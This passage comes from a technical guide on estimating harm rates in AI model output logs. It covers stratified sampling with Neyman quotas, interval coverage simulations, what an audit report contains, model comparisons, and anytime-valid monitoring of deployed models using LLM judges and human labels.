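1. Choose a plausible harmful share for each stratum and calculate the harm rate these shares imply.
2. For each stratum, draw a random number of harmful labels, given its quota and its assumed share.
3. Calculate the estimate and the interval exactly as planned for the real audit.
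4. Record whether the interval contains the harm rate from the first step, lies below it or lies above it.
5. Repeat this about 10,000 times, which measures coverage to within about 0.4 percentage points.
6. Repeat the whole simulation with other plausible shares, especially higher ones for the unflagged strata.

The table shows approximate results for the Neyman quotas in the example log when the share in the unflagged part of topic A varies and the other shares stay the same. The flagged strata are treated as normally distributed.

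| True share in topic A, unflagged | Coverage, normal interval | Normal interval entirely too low | Coverage, combined Wilson limits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 94% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 93% | 6% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 7% | 95% |
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 95% |

The combined Wilson interval lies entirely below the true rate in less than 1% of audits in every row. When it misses the true rate, it nearly always lies above it and so overstates the harm. Overstating harm is usually the better error in a safety report, and the example log gives good reason to prefer this interval to the normal one.

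If the quotas depend on a pilot, each simulated audit has to repeat the pilot and recalculate the quotas. Otherwise the simulation would miss the low coverage that Liu and colleagues found. If people have labelled an old log in full, replay can measure coverage as well as precision. Torabi and colleagues had no such log, so they took the real classifier scores and used a curve based on historical data to estimate the chance of a violation at each score. They drew samples with the sampling weights in actual use and generated the labels from the curve.

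The simulated coverage depends on the harmful share assumed for each stratum, and it may be wrong if, for example, the auditor assumes 0.2% and the true share is 2%. The auditor can repeat the simulation with several assumed shares to see whether the choice of interval changes.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the estimate and judge the interval. The report should therefore state:

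- which outputs the log contains, what period they cover, and whether the rate counts responses, prompts, conversations or views
- the definition of harm, the number of reviewers per output and how often they disagreed
- the judge's model version and instructions, and confirmation that its verdicts did not change after the draw
- how the auditor defined the strata, with the numbers of outputs, labels and harmful labels in each
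- whether the quotas were fixed before labelling or depended on a pilot
- the estimator, including any weight on the judge's verdicts
- the type of interval, its confidence level, any prior, and whether it covers this log or also new prompts
- an upper bound for every stratum with no harmful labels
- the simulated coverage and the harmful shares assumed in the simulation
- how many sampled outputs have no label, and how the estimate treats them

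Pinterest automatically stores much of this for every daily run, including the sampled items and their weights, the prompt, policy and model versions, the interval width, and the share of sampled items that broke the policy.

For the audit in this section, the main result could read: "We estimate that 4.3% of the 100,000 outputs were harmful (95% interval 3.9% to 5.2%, from Wilson limits combined across four strata). Reviewers found no harmful outputs among 378 sampled from the 76,000 unflagged outputs in topic A, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.79% on the harmful rate in that group. The interval does not account for reviewer errors."

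## Rates by topic, comparisons between models and repeated audits

The Neyman quotas for the example log give the most precise estimate of the whole log's harm rate. The auditor may also want to use the 1,000 labels to report a rate for each topic, compare two models or detect a rise in harm from month to month. The best division of the labels is different for each of these uses.

### Rates for each topic

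To estimate one topic's rate, the auditor weights its strata by their shares of the topic instead of their shares of the log. Under the Neyman quotas, topic A gets 556 labels and topic B gets 444. The standard error is 0.265 percentage points for topic A, whose true rate is 4.19%, and 0.946 points for topic B, whose true rate is 5.70%. Labels vary more in topic B, but an error there has little effect on the overall rate because the topic makes up only a fifth of the log.

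The two rates differ by 1.51 points, with a standard error of 0.98 points, so only about a third of such audits would show a significant difference at the 5% level. Proportional allocation would be worse, giving topic B's rate a standard error of 1.54 points.

To see what other divisions would do, multiply each stratum's share of its topic by its standard deviation and add up the results for topic $k$. Call the sum $D_k$. It is 0.062 for topic A and 0.199 for topic B. If topic $k$ gets $n_k$ labels and Neyman's rule divides them among its strata, the variance of the topic's estimated rate is $D_k^2/n_k$. An auditor who gives each topic an importance weight $w_k$ would minimise the weighted sum of these variances, which leads to

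$$n_k \propto \sqrt{w_k}\,D_k.$$

Setting $w_k$ to the square of the topic's share of the log reproduces the original quotas. Equal weights treat the topics as equally important. Weights equal to the shares themselves are a compromise between the two.

An auditor might instead want to minimize the largest standard error among the topic estimates. Moving labels to the topic with the larger standard error helps until the two standard errors are equal, which happens when $n_k \propto D_k^2$.

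| Aim | Labels in A | Labels in B | Standard error, whole log | Standard error, A | Standard error, B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole log | 556 | 444 | 0.284 | 0.265 | 0.946 |
| Compromise | 385 | 615 | 0.301 | 0.318 | 0.804 |
| Topics equally important | 239 | 761 | 0.354 | 0.404 | 0.723 |
| Worst topic | 89 | 911 | 0.546 | 0.662 | 0.660 |

The compromise raises the standard error for the whole log by just 6% and lowers the one for topic B by 15%. Optimising for the worst topic makes the overall estimate less precise than proportional allocation would. It also leaves only about 60 labels for the unflagged part of topic A, and nearly nine in ten samples of that size would contain no harmful output.

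Minimum counts are easier to explain to readers of a report. If the standard error for topic B must not exceed 0.75 points, topic B needs about 707 labels, and the other 293 go to topic A. The standard error for the whole log is then 0.328 points. With many topics, such minimums quickly use up the budget. In a log of 20 equal-sized topics with the same make-up, each topic's standard error would be about 4.5 times that of the whole log.

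Reporting more topics also raises the chance that at least one interval does not contain its true rate. With 20 independent intervals, each with 95% coverage, that chance is 64%. Using 99.75% intervals lowers it to about 5% but makes each interval about 54% wider.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied the same problem with many separate tasks. Their rule gives each task labels in proportion to $\sqrt{w_k A_k/c_k}$, where $c_k$ is the cost of a label and $A_k$ is the variance that remains after the best use of the AI's prediction. $A_k$ is unknown in advance, so their method estimates it as labels arrive. It assigns each new label to the task where it could reduce the error most, based on an upper confidence bound on $A_k$ instead of the estimate itself. Using the upper bound would suit harm audits, because it would stay above zero for a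 topic with no harmful labels so far.

A test of the method covered 68 survey tasks with more than 2,000 respondents. For 38% of the questions, the LLM's predictions did not reduce the variance. Giving every task the same number of labels produced an error 10% to 12% above the best possible, while the method's error was 2% to 6% above it. When tasks were similarly difficult, an equal split was nearly as good as the method. These results come from survey answers and may not carry over to rare harms. Quotas that depend on earlier labels also raise the same problems for confidence intervals as a pilot does.

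### Comparing two models

For two models with estimated harm rates $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_1,\hat\theta_2).$$

The covariance is zero if the auditor samples the two logs separately. If each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.284 points, the difference then has a standard error of 0.40 points. If both models answered the same prompts, as in OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, the auditor can label both answers to each sampled prompt. Prompts that lead one model to produce harmful output often lead the other to do so too, so the errors in the two estimates tend to move together and partly cancel in the difference.

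Suppose both models have a harm rate of 4.49% and the auditor labels responses to 1,000 randomly drawn prompts for each. If the two models get different prompts, the standard error of the difference in harm rates is 0.93 percentage points. If they get the same prompts and the correlation between their labels is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.66 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of labels.

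Stratifying makes it harder to audit the same prompts for both models because the judge may flag one model's answer to a prompt and not the other's. Liu and colleagues kept separate strata for each system but shuffled the prompts only once. A stratum with a quota of 20 takes the first 20 prompts on the shuffled list that belong to it. Each system still has a random sample within every stratum, and the systems' samples have many prompts in common.

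An auditor interested only in the difference between two models' rates can define strata according to whether the judge flagged both answers, only one, or neither. Neyman's rule should then use the standard deviation of the difference between the two labels. Suppose 80% of each model's answers are harmful in a group of prompts where both are flagged. If the models' harmful answers were independent, the difference would have a variance of 0.32. If exactly one of the two answers were harmful for only 10% of prompts, the variance would be 0.10. The auditor would then need many labels from this group to estimate each model's rate, but far fewer to compare the two models.

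*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent rule for selecting individual cases. Each case's chance of being audited is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the two systems' residuals, with a minimum chance for every case. Adding the separate residual variances would be wrong because it ignores the covariance between the residuals.

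### Choosing the best of several systems

A plan that improves most individual estimates can still make it harder to find the best system. The score-based quotas that Liu and colleagues tested on AttributedQA lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But when all the systems shared one shuffled list of questions, with 250 labels per system, these quotas identified the best system in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas.

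| Quotas | Pairs in the wrong order | Best system identified | Share of the true top three found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| Based on scores | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| 50 labels proportional, the rest based on scores | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Average of score-based and pilot-based quotas after a 50-label pilot | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

The score-based quotas reduced the covariance between systems, which accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of a difference. For the best system and its two closest rivals, the variance rose mainly because the individual estimates became less precise. Choosing a winner depends mostly on these three systems, so improvements for the others do not help much.

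A poor plan causes fewer errors when there are more labels. With 100 labels per system, score-based quotas led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time and proportional quotas 10.1%. With 350, the figures were 0.7% and 0.2%. No plan in the table is best on every measure, so an auditor should test plans on old, fully labelled data using the decision the audit is meant to support.

Using the judge alone is riskier. Ao and colleagues proved that no amount of judge scoring can guarantee the right choice if the judge's bias may differ between systems. Suppose the judge flags 5% of a new model's outputs and 6% of the old model's outputs in the example log. If 95% of the new model's flags are right, its harm rate is at least 4.75%, which is above the old model's 4.49%.

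Ao and colleagues' procedure scores outputs with the judge, audits some at random with known probabilities, and concentrates on the systems that could still be the best. It stops when the leading system's confidence interval no longer overlaps the others. In simulations from an earlier version of the paper, auditing according to Neyman's principle cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with auditing at a uniform rate. On a task of classifying customer support tickets, the procedure found the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%.

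Sharing human labels between systems can save more. If a person records what a customer wanted, auditors can use that label to check every system's classification of the request. Harm labels can rarely be shared because each one usually describes a single response. Reviewers could create shareable labels by judging the prompt instead, for example by recording whether a model should refuse it.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

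An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one audit of a size chosen in advance. Suppose a company audits a new log every week and raises an alarm whenever the whole interval is above a limit of 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5% every week, each audit has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm when the interval works as intended. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 73%.

The same problem arises when an auditor keeps adding labels to one sample and stops as soon as the result looks clear. Ten evenly spaced checks raise a 5% chance of error to about 19%, and with unlimited checks an error is eventually certain.

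Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed tests that allow continuous monitoring without increasing the false-alarm rate. They also argued that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that do not make the model perform much worse. Their approach replaces separate intervals with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain their true values at once with a stated probability. If $C_t$ is the interval after check $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the quantity it estimates, then

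$$P(\theta_t \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This property, called *anytime validity*, lets the auditor check the results after every batch and use them to decide when to stop.

### How a confidence sequence works

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine someone betting against each possible harm rate $\mu$, starting with one dollar for each rate. After each randomly drawn label $y$, the bettor's money is multiplied by $1+\beta(y-\mu)$, where $\beta$ is a stake fixed before the draw and small enough to keep the result positive. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The 95% confidence sequence keeps every rate against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 dollars.

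*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction with LLM judges. It replaces $y-\mu$ with a combination of judge outputs and human labels, where each label is weighted by the inverse of its audit probability. *Empirical likelihood*, a method that reweights observations to satisfy known constraints, identifies the best combination, which the procedure estimates from earlier data only. As labels arrive, the procedure also estimates where human labels vary most and selects those cases for audit more often, which applies Neyman's rule to individual outputs.

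In tests on Chatbot Arena, the method estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two answers was better. It needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. It needed about 17% fewer labels at the same width when estimating how many news headlines contained misinformation. In simulations, auditing wherever the judges disagreed was much worse than auditing at a uniform rate, because disagreement between judges did not show where the human labels varied.

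Protecting against repeated checks makes the intervals wider. In the main simulation, with 10,000 items and a target of auditing a fifth of them, the final interval was on average 47.2% to 52.6%, or 5.4 percentage points wide. The interval for a single planned check was 3.4 points wide. Closing that gap would take roughly two and a half times as many labels.

These tests all estimated rates near one half. A 10-point interval is of little use for a harm rate of about 4%, so the savings may differ in a harm audit. The method also assumes that the stream of outputs does not change over time and that human labels contain no errors.

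Intervals with guarantees that hold exactly for any sample size can be very wide when the auditor labels few outputs. Ao and colleagues base the width of their intervals on the smallest chance any output has of being audited. If every output in the example log had a 1% chance, their formula would give a margin of error of more than 100 percentage points. They describe this part of their method as conservative.

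### Monitoring a deployed model

GLIDE's monitor accepts an approximate guarantee in return for a much narrower margin. For each batch of outputs, it calculates a PPI++ estimate and its variance. After $t$ batches, let $\bar R_t$ be the average of the estimates and $\nu_t$ the sum of their variances. With $K_t = 1+\eta^2\nu_t$, Merad and colleagues use the lower bound

$$L_t = \bar R_t - \frac{1}{\eta t}\sqrt{2K_t\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{K_t}}{2\delta}\right)}$$

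and raise an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm. The auditor sets $\eta$ by choosing the batch at which the bound should be tightest. For a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound at that batch is 2.78 standard errors below the average, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided bound.

The monitor averages over the whole history, so it reacts slowly to a change after a long stable period. Suppose a company audits logs like the example every week, with a standard error of 0.284 points, a limit of 5% and a bound that is tightest at week 10. Ignoring random variation in the estimates, if the harm rate rises from 4.49% to 6% after 10 stable weeks, the alarm would come 9 weeks later. After 50 stable weeks, it would come 34 weeks after the rise. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window instead.

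For a fixed number of checks, a simpler method is to divide the false-alarm allowance among them. Spreading 5% over 52 weekly audits means raising an alarm only when an estimate is more than 3.1 standard errors above the limit. This threshold would detect the rise to 6% in its first week about two thirds of the time. The method works less well for a small, lasting rise, which may never stand out in a single week.

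Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed the method behind GLIDE's monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They proved that the method's false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the judge is, as long as the judge's weight depends only on earlier batches. Their version compares current errors with the error rate before deployment plus a tolerance, rather than a fixed limit.

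In one test, a small model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Each step had one human label and 15 outputs graded only by the judge. The average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. Better judges shortened the delay. With the weight adjusted over time, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

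GLIDE's guarantee requires each batch's estimate to be approximately normal. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per batch, but that is often too few when harm is rare. The monitor also does not yet support stratified estimates, so an auditor using Neyman quotas would have to put those estimates and their variances into the formula separately, and should simulate the false-alarm rate first.

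### When to draw new labels or new strata

Labels from an old log can help plan the next audit, but they cannot correct its result without further assumptions. Merad and colleagues say the assumption most often violated in practice is that the labelled outputs resemble the outputs the estimate covers, and that it usually fails because people labelled the former earlier. Ye and colleagues also warn that estimates of an AI's reliability may not carry over to new populations, prompts or models.

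| Change | Human labels | Strata |
|---|---|---|
| New log, with the same product and judge | Draw new ones | Keep the definitions and update the sizes |
| New kinds of prompts or users | Draw new ones | Add strata for new topics |
| New version of the audited model | Draw new ones | Keep the definitions, but treat the old spreads as uncertain |
| New judge for the same log | Keep the old ones | Redefine them for the next sample |
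| New definition of harm | Relabel old outputs or draw new ones | Check whether the old boundaries still separate the judge's errors |

Human labels for an existing log remain usable when the judge changes, because they describe the outputs rather than the judge's verdicts. The auditor can run the new judge on the whole log and recalculate the correction with the original inclusion probabilities. This is valid as long as nobody used those labels to choose or improve the judge. In a monitor, the auditor can change the judge between batches without biasing the estimates if each batch has its own randomly sampled human labels and a single judge grades the whole batch.

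When the audited model changes, the first audit should move back towards proportional quotas, because the new model may produce harm where the old one did not. If the definition of harm changes, a difference between the old and new rates could come from the definition alone, so reviewers would need to relabel a random sample of old outputs under the new rubric to continue the series.
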